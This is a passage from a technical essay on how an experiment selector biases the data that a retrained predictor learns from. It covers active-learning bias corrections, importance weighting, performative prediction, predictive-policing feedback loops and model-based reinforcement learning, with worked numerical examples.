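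Every label in this record is correct, and the learner has kept them all. But it never requests labels from group 2, because it is already confident that the whole group is minus. A more flexible classifier wouldn't help by itself, as it would still have no labels from that group. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in many dimensions, where such a group could go unnoticed in more places.

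One remedy is to keep every threshold that is still compatible with the labels, allowing for some error, instead of relying on a single best guess. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes an algorithm that does this and requests a label for any point that those thresholds label differently. At the start, the compatible thresholds include all those between the two outer groups. These give group 2 different labels, so the algorithm requests labels there. Where all the remaining thresholds give the same label, the algorithm fills in that label itself, so that no region drops out of the training data. A filled-in label may be wrong, but it changes the measured error of all the remaining thresholds by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

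Laboratories accept these complications because active learning can greatly reduce the number of experiments they need. If some threshold classifies every input correctly, a learner that labels random points may need a million labels to locate it as accurately as binary search does with about 20.

### Correcting the bias after the fact

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, looked for weights that undo the selector's influence. In their setting, the learner labels M inputs from a pool of N, and the goal is to estimate the average loss over the whole population. An unweighted average of the loss over the M chosen points is biased, and usually too high, because the learner has chosen the hard points.

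Their corrected estimator, called LURE, gives the m-th chosen point the weight

```
v_m  =  1  +  (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) · q_m)  −  1 ]
```

where q_m is the probability with which the selector chose that point. At step m there are N − m + 1 unlabelled points left. A selector that picked among them at random would have q_m = 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracket would be zero and the weight 1. If the selector was twice as likely as that to choose the point, and M is small compared with N, the weight is about one half. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the weighted average is right in expectation for any fixed predictor.

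The proof requires every unlabelled point to have some chance of being picked next. A selector that always takes the top-scoring experiment does not meet this requirement, and neither does the learner that ignores group 2. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking at random in a small share of turns. A laboratory that wants to use LURE has to make its selector partly random and record the probability of each pick when it is made.

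Compared with training without the weights, training with them greatly improved a straight line fitted to curved data, bringing it close to the line that the full pool would have given. But a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits, had slightly worse loss and accuracy on test images, even though the weights had removed the bias from its loss estimate without increasing the variance. In other versions of the experiment, with images of clothing or a different approximation to Bayesian inference, the weights either made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

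They attribute this to a second bias with the opposite sign. A flexible network fits its training points better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low as an estimate of the true loss, while the selector's preference for hard points makes it too high. For the line, overfitting was small, so removing the selection bias only helped. For the network on handwritten digits, the two biases were about the same size, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it. On this account, active learning acts as a crude form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

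Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used a network that assigns probabilities to its own possible depths and gives shallow ones more probability when data are scarce, so it overfits less. If overfitting had spoiled the correction, LURE should help this network. Over 40 repetitions per dataset, LURE's weights removed the bias in the loss estimate as intended but had almost no effect on the test loss. Murray and colleagues think variance is the more likely cause. Weighting lets a few points with large weights dominate the fit, which makes the result depend more on chance, and this affects flexible models more than straight lines. They also doubt that an error from variance can cancel a bias.

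This result counts against cancellation as a full explanation. Under both accounts, however, reweighting the training data does little or nothing to improve a flexible network.

### Large networks and weights

The results in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) seem at first to suggest that a large network would be immune to the selector. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs and multiplied the loss on one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks agreed about a given test image, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

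The weights fade because these networks can classify every training image correctly, so they don't have to accept an error on one image to avoid an error on another. In a rough calculation, the loss for a correctly classified image is about e^(−s), where s is the network's score in favour of the right answer. Multiplying this loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering s by ln 256, or about 5.5. Training keeps raising s, and a shift that is large when s is 3 is trivial when s is 500. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

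But an experiment selector doesn't work by attaching weights. It decides which experiments exist in the record at all. Byrd and Lipton tested something closer to this by deleting part of one class from the training set. The networks then assigned more test images of every kind, and even random noise, to the class that was still complete. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. So in these networks the selection left its mark and the standard correction failed to remove it. (They deleted images by label, which in a laboratory would be outcome selection. With cats and dogs the picture practically determines the label, so the deletion also removed a region of inputs.)

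*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models, describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting, in which unselected samples have a weight of zero. That description is exact in the weighted-KL formula. But for a network that can fit everything, a weight of 1/256 is very different from a weight of zero, because with enough training the network will fit a point with any positive weight, while it learns nothing from a point that isn't in the training data.

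Ordinary weights still have an effect in several other situations, including when training stops early. People usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes over the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the weights' effect took more than 100 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tracks training in a small network with four classes of digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones from each other. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually leads to the same result.

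A predictor of outcomes needs good probabilities as well as good top guesses. Byrd and Lipton note that when networks train far beyond the point of zero error, the loss on held-out data starts to rise even while their classifications improve. A laboratory that cares about calibrated forecasts would stop training before the loss rises, while q still affects the predictor. In their experiments, part of the importance weights' effect was also restored by L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, and by batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

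Another is retraining only the last layer of a large network, which updates it on new data with little computation. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies the case where this layer has fewer parameters than there are new examples, so it can't fit them all. To give a rare class the same error rate as a common one, the traditional method weights each rare example by the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare class's. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data, that weight is 4. The paper's formula also accounts for the number of parameters per example. With one parameter for every five examples, the right weight is 7. With more than two for every five, no weight makes the error rates equal.

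For some models, changing the balance of existing data does little. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweights the training tasks of models that learn new tasks from examples in their input, to imitate a more even spread of tasks. The benefit was small when the test tasks differed greatly from the training tasks, and almost zero in one family of distributions.

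### When capacity runs out

Language models are small compared with the world's text, and they usually aren't trained on most of it. They can't fit everything, so the weighted-KL result applies to them in practice.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* how abrupt the effect can be. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 25 percent of the training text or less. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, still had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30 percent of the text, but reached 80 percent accuracy when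 they made up 40 percent.

Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer at a share of 20 percent, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still memorized almost nothing.

They explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity uses each unit of it where the loss falls the most. Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up, which is its q(x). As long as web text reduces the loss more per unit of capacity, the best model stores no biographies. Once the biographies' share of the data passes a threshold, storing them reduces the loss more, and the model starts to store them in bulk. The threshold falls with model size along a power law, so a small model may learn none of the biographies from a mixture that works for a large one.

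In the retraining loop, a selector can therefore change what the predictor learns without excluding anything. If a change of objective cuts the share of some class of experiments from 40 percent to 20 percent, a small predictor could lose its ability to predict that class altogether, even though every result is still in the record. Biographies are an extreme case because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, while chemical reactions share regularities. But Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of jump when the model had to learn a rule for calculating the slope between two points.

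Removing a random part of the biographies, while keeping the total share of biographies in the text the same, made the model memorize more of them, because each remaining fact appeared more often.

### Chemists as selectors

Humans have been selecting experiments the longest. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines how chemists choose ingredients for a family of metal oxide crystals that form around amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. In the reported crystal structures, 17 percent of the amines accounted for 79 percent of the compounds. Reported structures come only from successful experiments, so this figure reflects both which experiments chemists chose and which ones worked. But unpublished laboratory notebooks showed a similarly lopsided choice of reaction conditions.

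Chemists seem to favour these amines more out of imitation than because they work. Jia and colleagues ran 548 experiments with randomly generated settings and found no correlation between the popularity of an ingredient, or of a set of conditions, and success. They then trained models to predict reaction outcomes, and a smaller set of random experiments produced better models than a larger set of human choices.

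So the way people choose experiments can measurably worsen a predictor, and more data of the same kind may not fix it. The reason is less clear. The models may have been too simple for the chemistry, like the straight line, or they may have had too few examples of unpopular conditions, like the quadratic that has to predict the left side from the right. Chemists' habits also aren't an objective in the sense of U, because nobody set out to make popular amines look good.

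For automated laboratories, the cleanest test would fit the same model separately to three records of equal length, one from a selector that pursues a target, one from a selector that pursues information and one from random choice, and compare the forecasts on a fresh set of random experiments. The dye laboratory already has some of what this test needs, since the random mixtures that open each campaign could serve as test cases for models fitted to the other campaigns. A Gaussian process fitted mostly to yellow wells would probably be more unsure than wrong about red ones. But it usually estimates from its data how quickly the readings change as the mixture changes, so if they change slowly among the yellow wells and quickly among the red, it will be too confident about red.

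## Where repeated retraining settles

The laboratories that fitted a line to y = x² chose their range of experiments only once. In the retraining loop, the range depends on the fitted line, so each refit can change the range. The loop may reach a predictor that further refits leave unchanged, or the predictor may keep changing forever.

### Models that move their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general framework for models that influence the data they later meet. A bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, for example, and the high rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on the forecasts of model θ. (The record D is a sample from such distributions.) The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly θ predicts a data point z. Two formulas then describe the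 loop:

```
performative risk:   PR(θ)   =  average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)
retraining:          θ_t+1   =  the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t)
```

Changing θ in the performative risk changes both the forecasts and the data. Retraining instead fits the new model to fixed data from the old model θ_t, a procedure Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation. A stable point is a model that retraining returns unchanged, and an optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk.

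One of their examples shows that the stable and optimal points can differ. A coin's chance of heads depends on a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and also on the forecast. The model forecasts ½ + θx, and the true chance is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At that stable point, the model forecasts 75 percent for x = 1, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal point is θ = 1/3, where the forecast for x = 1 is 83 percent but the true chance is only 77 percent. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty. This makes the coin easier to predict, which outweighs the error in the forecast.

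Stable points are also much easier to recognise than optimal ones. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, one can check whether a model is stable using only the data it brings about, by refitting on that data and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that each would bring about.

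### A condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
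- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point move.
- γ is the least upward curvature of the loss in any direction. If the gradient at some point has size g, the minimum is at most g/γ away. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

The proof bounds the distance between the refits of two models that start a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given parameters the two gradients differ by at most βεd. At one model's refit, the gradient on that model's data is zero, so the gradient on the other model's data is at most βεd. The curvature condition then implies that the two refits are at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and repeated rounds bring them all to the same stable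 point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point by a factor of about 1,000. With a ratio of 0.99, reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 460 rounds.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, in a world where y equals εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so each refit jumps to the end of the range with the opposite sign to the current model. The model then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

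The theorem is about finding a stable point, and a related result shows that this point is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one. Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. When the model has little influence on its data, the two points are almost the same.

### When only the experiments move

A coin that reacts to forecasts has no counterpart in the dye laboratory, where a mixture absorbs the same amount of light whatever the Gaussian process forecast. The predictor there can affect only which mixtures the robot makes. In this special case

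```
D(θ)  =  q_θ(x) · P(y|x)
```

where q_θ(x) is the share of experiments that the selector devotes to x when it consults predictor θ. Nature's response P(y|x) has no θ in it, and the selection objective U enters only through q_θ.

If the model class contains the true model, the true parameters fit best for every q, so they are a stable point under every selector. Other stable points can exist too, since the low forecast for recipe B also persisted through every refit.

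A misspecified predictor's best fit depends on q, so it generally has no stable point that suits every selector. The straight line shows what can happen instead.

### The line chooses its own range

Let the truth again be y = x² for x between −2 and 2, and let the batches of experiments be equal in size and so large that chance has no effect. The first batch covers [0, 1], and the least-squares line through it is y = x − 1/6. A straight line that isn't flat has its highest and lowest values at the ends of the range, so a selector that relies on it always chooses an end and runs the next batch there, on [1, 2] or [−2, −1].

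A selector that seeks high readings moves right, because the line rises. The refit on [1, 2] gives 3x − 13/6, which also rises, so the selector stays there and later refits change nothing. If the first batch had covered [−1, 0], the same selector would have moved left and stayed there, and the refitted line would have had a slope of −3. The first batch therefore determines which of the two stable points the selector reaches.

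A selector that seeks low readings starts by going left, where the rising line is lowest. If the laboratory refits on only the newest batch, it gets −3x − 13/6, a falling line, so the selector moves to the right. The refit there gives a rising line, so the selector moves left again, and the cycle repeats for ever. Each line forecasts an average reading of −6.67 for the next batch, but the actual average is 2.33 every time.

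The slopes after the first few refits are:

| Refit | High readings, newest batch | High readings, all data | Low readings, newest batch | Low readings, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.09 | 3 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.15 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.21 | 3 | −0.07 |

If the laboratory that wants high readings keeps all its data, its slope still approaches 3, only more slowly. For the other laboratory, keeping all the data stops the large swings. Whenever the line tilts one way, the next batch pulls it back, and over time about half the data comes from each end. The line approaches a flat one at 7/3.

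That flat line correctly forecasts the average reading at both ends, but it is wrong by 2.33 at the true minimum, x = 0. The selector never chooses the unit interval centred on 0, where the average reading would be 0.08. The first batch contained readings close to zero, but the growing number of batches from the ends outweighs them.

The two objectives therefore lead to different predictors, even though the world, model class, loss and first batch are the same. This difference doesn't improve the results for either objective. The laboratory that wants low readings averages 7/3 per batch, the highest average possible on any unit interval, and it would get the same average with the other laboratory's line.

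### Selectors that jump

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the low-reading selector, because a small change in the line can make its data jump. At a slope of 0.001 the selector samples the left end, and at −0.001 it samples the right end. This change of 0.002 in the parameters moves the data a distance of 3, so ε would have to be at least 1,500. Smaller changes across zero would require even larger values, so no finite ε is enough. A selector that always runs the top-scoring experiment can produce such a jump wherever two experiments tie for first place.

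Thresholds have the same effect outside the laboratory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) includes the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a pupil gets help, and the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

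If the response were continuous, a self-consistent forecast would have to exist in simple cases. The economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed this in the 1950s for published forecasts of prices and elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument by drawing a square with the forecast on one axis and the outcome it causes on the other. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. For the low-reading selector that uses only its newest batch, the corresponding curve plots the next slope against the current one. It jumps from 3 to −3 at zero and misses the diagonal.

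A selector that responds less abruptly to the slope can remove the cycle. Suppose a selector seeking low readings runs a share 1/(1 + e^(2b)) of its experiments at the right end, where b is the current slope. At a slope of 1, it runs 88 percent of its experiments on the left. The next two slopes are −0.19 and 0.02, and the line soon becomes flat, even though each refit uses only the newest batch. If 10 replaces 2 in the formula, more than 99.99 percent of the experiments go to the left at a slope of 1, and the slopes again swing between about 3 and −3. Some randomness in the selector can settle the loop, but the resulting flat line is still useless for finding the minimum.

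In the low-reading laboratory, refitting on all past data settled without any randomness, and Farina and Perdomo explain why this works more generally. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. A low-regret algorithm produces T models, and the predictor draws one of them at random for each forecast. On the data that this mixture brings about, no single model's average loss is lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. The theorem assumes a bounded loss but places no condition on D(θ), so the data may change abruptly when the model changes slightly.

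The proof relies on a property of low-regret algorithms that people originally wanted for playing against opponents. Their guarantee holds even if an opponent sees the latest model before choosing the next loss. Data that react to the model are no worse than such an opponent. If the loss has curvature γ and its gradient never exceeds G, refitting on all past data keeps the gap below

```
(G² / 2γ) · (ln T + 1) / T
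```

The part that depends on T falls from 0.056 after 100 rounds to 0.001 after 10,000. Squared error for a straight line lacks the required curvature at a single data point, because many lines pass through it. Farina and Perdomo get a similar guarantee for this case with a different updating method.

Refitting on only the newest batch doesn't have low regret, so a mixture of its models isn't guaranteed to be stable. In the low-reading laboratory, a random choice between the lines with slopes 3 and −3 would be off by 9 on average in each new batch, while the flat line's average squared error would be below 1. The dye laboratory's loop refits on its whole record, which makes endless large swings less likely there.

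The guarantee covers only the data that the mixture produces. Lines close to the flat one give forecasts that are far off at x = 0, but they still satisfy the guarantee because no other line does much better on readings from the two ends.

Finding one stable model instead of a mixture can be far harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The paper also proves that in the worst case any method based on refitting needs exponentially many refits.

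In their hard cases, the model changes the outcomes. An experiment selector can produce the same cases if the predictor ignores its inputs, because choosing x then means choosing which y the predictor has to fit. But these are worst cases, and a model class that contains the true relationship between x and y avoids them if the selector covers enough experiments.

### Choices and beliefs that fit each other

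Economists have described the same resting points in terms of beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who learn with a model that may be wrong and act on what they learn. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that a person chooses action x. A pattern of choices σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief about θ meets two conditions:

1. Every action the person takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
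2. The belief gives weight only to values of θ that minimise

```
K(σ, θ)  =  Σ_x σ(x) · KL( P(y|x) || p_θ(y|x) )
```

K is the weighted divergence that likelihood training minimizes, with the person's own choices as the weights. In a laboratory, the selection objective supplies the payoff in condition 1 but does not appear in condition 2. If the model class contains the truth, the belief is correct about every action the person takes, and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the model class is misspecified, there can also be equilibria in which people are wrong even about actions they take regularly.

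Changing the payoff in condition 1 from high to low readings changes which predictor can last. For a selector that seeks high readings, sampling only the right end is an equilibrium, because the best-fitting line there has a slope of 3 and so gives the right end the highest forecasts. For a selector that seeks low readings, this is not an equilibrium, because the same line gives the left end the lowest forecasts. That selector's only equilibrium between the two ends is an even split. The best-fitting line is then flat, so both ends have the same forecast and either choice is optimal.

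(The even split is also an equilibrium for the high-reading selector, but a precarious one. If slightly more experiments fall on the right, the line tilts upwards there and draws more experiments to that end.)

Esponda and Pouzo's example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2 the average demand is 34, and at 10 it is 2, so the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The monopolist believes that demand at price p is a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

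If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This line matches sales at 2 exactly, but it forecasts demand of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100. The monopolist therefore switches to 10. If the price stays at 10, every best-fitting line forecasts more revenue at 2, and the monopolist switches back. In the only equilibrium, the price is 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, and forecast revenue is 66.67 at both prices.

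Every game in Esponda and Pouzo's framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, but people may not reach one. They prove that if behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium. For this result, they add small random shocks to the payoffs, which smooth out jumps in behaviour much as a less abrupt selector does.

Economists already knew that behaviour might not settle. Esponda and Pouzo report that Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that no single price can be a steady state in a special case of the monopolist. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) cite Nyarko's paper as evidence that beliefs can fail to converge under economically natural conditions. They prove convergence for a class of models in which states and actions vary continuously and a single number summarises the person's beliefs. A laboratory with a large misspecified network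 and a choice among separate recipes is well outside that class.

### Counting incidents without counting visits

Some police forces use software that forecasts crime from past incidents, then send officers where the forecasts are highest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the officer visits. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, which happens at the area's true rate, another ball of the same colour is added.

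If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls converges to a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between the areas is equally likely. If the crime rates are instead 10 and 11 percent, all patrols end up in the area with the higher rate.

The second result matters less in practice than it might seem, at least when the rates are this similar. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, the number of balls for the worse area grows as the 1.1th power of the number for the better one. If each area starts with one ball, the worse area gets 90 percent of patrols only after the better one has recorded about 3.5 billion incidents. For any real police force, the early luck would matter far more. Forgetting old incidents speeds up the process, because they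 no longer slow changes in the shares.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated larger differences, using data from Oakland. In one pair of regions, the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, based on estimated drug use. When each ball in the urn had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each round, the simulation ended up with all patrols there within 1,000 days. Adding crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

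Unlike the errors of the straight line, this runaway happens because the urn counts incidents but not visits. Its contents therefore reflect how often crimes enter the record, which is q(x) · P(y|x), and an area with more patrols has more recorded crime even if its crime rate is the same. A predictor of crimes per visit would learn the true rates of 10 and 11 percent as long as the officer kept visiting both areas. A chemistry database that lists successful syntheses without the number of attempts can lead to the same mistake.

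The correction makes up for the missing count of visits. If 90 percent of patrols go to an area, the software discards 90 percent of the incidents that officers find there. Suppose two areas each have a crime rate of 10 percent, and officers make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other. They would expect to find 9 incidents in the first area and 1 in the second. Discarding 90 percent of the 9 and 10 percent of the 1 leaves 0.9 in each area. With this rule, the simulated urns appeared to converge to the correct shares.

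The rule also worked with PredPol, a commercial system, without any change to the software. In 300 simulated years per set-up, PredPol's patrol shares varied widely between runs when its input was unfiltered, and filtering made them fluctuate around the correct value. But the simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, which might make the correction fail.

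### Learning without steering

At a stable point the forecasts fit the data, and the data exist partly because of the forecasts. It can look as though the predictor had arranged its own success. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. They also show why likelihood training doesn't aim for such a place. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) the average loss of θ on the data that φ brings about. Then

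```
PR(θ)  =  Risk(θ, D(φ))  +  [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]
```

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the first term "learning" and lowering the bracketed term "steering". The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by θ's effect on the data. Refitting minimizes only the first term.

Suppose recipe M succeeds 60 percent of the time and recipe N 5 percent. A selector that seeks success gives 99 percent of its runs to the recipe with the better forecast and 1 percent to the other. With accurate forecasts, it mostly runs M, whose results are hard to predict, and the average log loss is 0.67. If the predictor instead forecasts 4 percent for M and 5 percent for N, the selector mostly runs N, which is easy to predict because it nearly always fails, and the average loss drops to 0.22.

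Retraining does not replace the accurate predictor with the false one. On the data that the accurate predictor brings about, the false predictor has a loss of 1.93, so refitting does not select it. The steering term of −1.71 would more than offset the extra loss, but line 4 of the loop never computes it. Even if the laboratory started with the false predictor, the occasional runs of M would correct it at the next refit, given a large enough batch. The false predictor is therefore unstable, even though its performative risk is much lower than the accurate predictor's.

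Without those occasional runs, the false forecast for M could last, like the one for recipe B, but no training step would have favoured it for making the data easier to predict. Steering also played no part in producing the line with a slope of 3. The selector chose experiments in [1, 2] because of its objective, and least squares fitted the line to the resulting data.

People who choose between predictors can still introduce steering. Suppose a laboratory uses several predictors for a month each and keeps the one with the lowest loss on that month's results. It is then comparing their performative risks, so it keeps the false predictor. Some of the optimisation methods that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey make this kind of comparison by design. They make small changes to a deployed model, measure its loss on the new data and adjust the model in whichever direction lowers that loss. A laboratory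 can avoid the problem by testing all its predictors on the same experiments. On a test set with equal numbers of runs of M and N, the accurate predictor has an average loss of 0.44 and the false one 1.07.

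## Whether the loop amounts to policy iteration

Although refitting does not steer the data, it changes the selector's choices, because the selector works from the latest forecasts. If those choices scored better under U after every refit, the loop would be improving a policy for U, even though line 4 doesn't contain U. Policy iteration, which *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) traces back to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard, improves policies in this way. The retraining loop as a whole is a rough version of policy iteration, though the predictor on its own is not.

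### Matching the steps

| | Policy iteration | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a policy | a selector that consults predictor θ |
| Evaluation | calculate the policy's long-run reward from every situation | refit θ, then calculate U for candidate experiments from the new forecasts |
| Improvement | in each situation, switch to the action with the highest value | run the experiment with the highest U |
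| End | no switch raises the value | no refit changes the choices |

The loop matches policy iteration least closely at the evaluation step. This step produces values in policy iteration, but the loop's refit produces only p(y|x), and the selector computes values by combining these forecasts with U. The policy can change without anyone editing the selector, because the same selection rule can make different choices with a new θ.

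The chemist's values for her habit of heating to 60 degrees don't help a colleague who cares about purity. A model of what comes out of the flask at each temperature would help him, because he could use it to evaluate any habit for any goal. Likewise, if a laboratory replaces U with U′ and keeps θ, it pursues U′ from its next choice onward.

The two procedures also need repeated rounds for different reasons. Policy iteration needs them because each evaluation covers only one policy. A selector with a full planner can run policy iteration to its end inside the model, before the robot makes a single real mixture. If the model were perfect, one turn of the loop would be enough. The loop needs more turns because the model is wrong, and some of its errors show up only when a new policy runs into them. (AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trains its network on the moves its own search prefers, is much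 closer to policy iteration proper.)

### A turn that makes the policy worse

Policy iteration with exact values never makes a policy worse, but the loop can. When the laboratory that wanted low readings from y = x² moved from [0, 1] to the left end, its average reading rose from 0.33 to 2.33 instead of falling to the −1.67 that its line had forecast. This happened even though the refit was correct and the selector correctly picked the lowest forecast.

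*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how general this is. The paper calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It considers worlds with finitely many situations and actions, and policies that may choose at random. Leaving aside models that give every policy the same value, a model either ranks all policies exactly as the real world does or reverses at least one pair. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

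The wrong rankings may be trivial, though. Let δ be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event after one action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and the paper's formula can be rearranged to give the threshold

```
ε  =  90δ / (1 + 9δ)
```

The model can't predict that a policy is better than another by more than ε if it is really worse by more than ε. The threshold is 0.83 for δ = 0.01 and 4.7 for δ = 0.1.

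A more accurate predictor can also lead to a worse policy. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the only choice that matters is at one fork in the road. One model is right only at the fork, and a second is wrong only there. The second has the lower prediction error, so likelihood training on an even sample of situations selects it, and the planner then chooses badly at the fork.

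This happens in larger systems too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Lambert and colleagues (2020) compared the likelihood of learned models with the reward earned by planning in them. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the correlation was as low as 0.07. They also altered a model so that the reward halved while its likelihood stayed the same. A better loss in line 4 is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved.

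### Fitting once

The loop has a guarantee, though a weaker one than policy iteration's. It comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), where "agnostic" means the model class need not contain the true system. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so J(π) is the total discounted cost of policy π, and lower is better.

They begin with a procedure that has no loop, which they call Batch. It draws situations and actions from a fixed exploration distribution ν, fits the best model to what happens next, plans in that model and returns the resulting policy π̂. Their Theorem 3.1 compares π̂ with any other policy π′:

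```
J(π̂)  ≤  J(π′)  +  ε_plan  +  ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε_model
```

- ε_plan is the planning error, which is how much better π′ does than π̂ inside the model.
- ε_model is the model's average error on data from ν. For each action, the error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of what comes next.
- H = γC/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor and C is the range of possible costs per step. It converts an error per step into an error in total cost.
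- c_π is the mismatch factor of policy π. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often π brings them about and how often ν samples them. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, its factor is at least 100.

If γ = 0.9 and C = 1, then H = 90 and the highest possible total cost is 10. Suppose the model error is 0.001, the planner makes no error, and the mismatch factors are 100 for the learned policy and 2 for the comparison policy. The last term is then 51 × 90 × 0.001 = 4.59. A model that is almost perfect on its training data could still lead to a policy whose total cost exceeds that of π′ by nearly half the maximum. A sharper analysis of Batch could not rule this out, because Ross and Bagnell constructed cases in which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

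Most of the 4.59 comes from the learned policy's mismatch factor. The model may greatly underestimate the cost where ν has few samples, and a planner minimizing cost will go there. Retraining in the loop corrects such optimistic errors, as it did when the selector overestimated recipe B and ran it, but they persist in Batch because it never refits.

### Fitting in a loop

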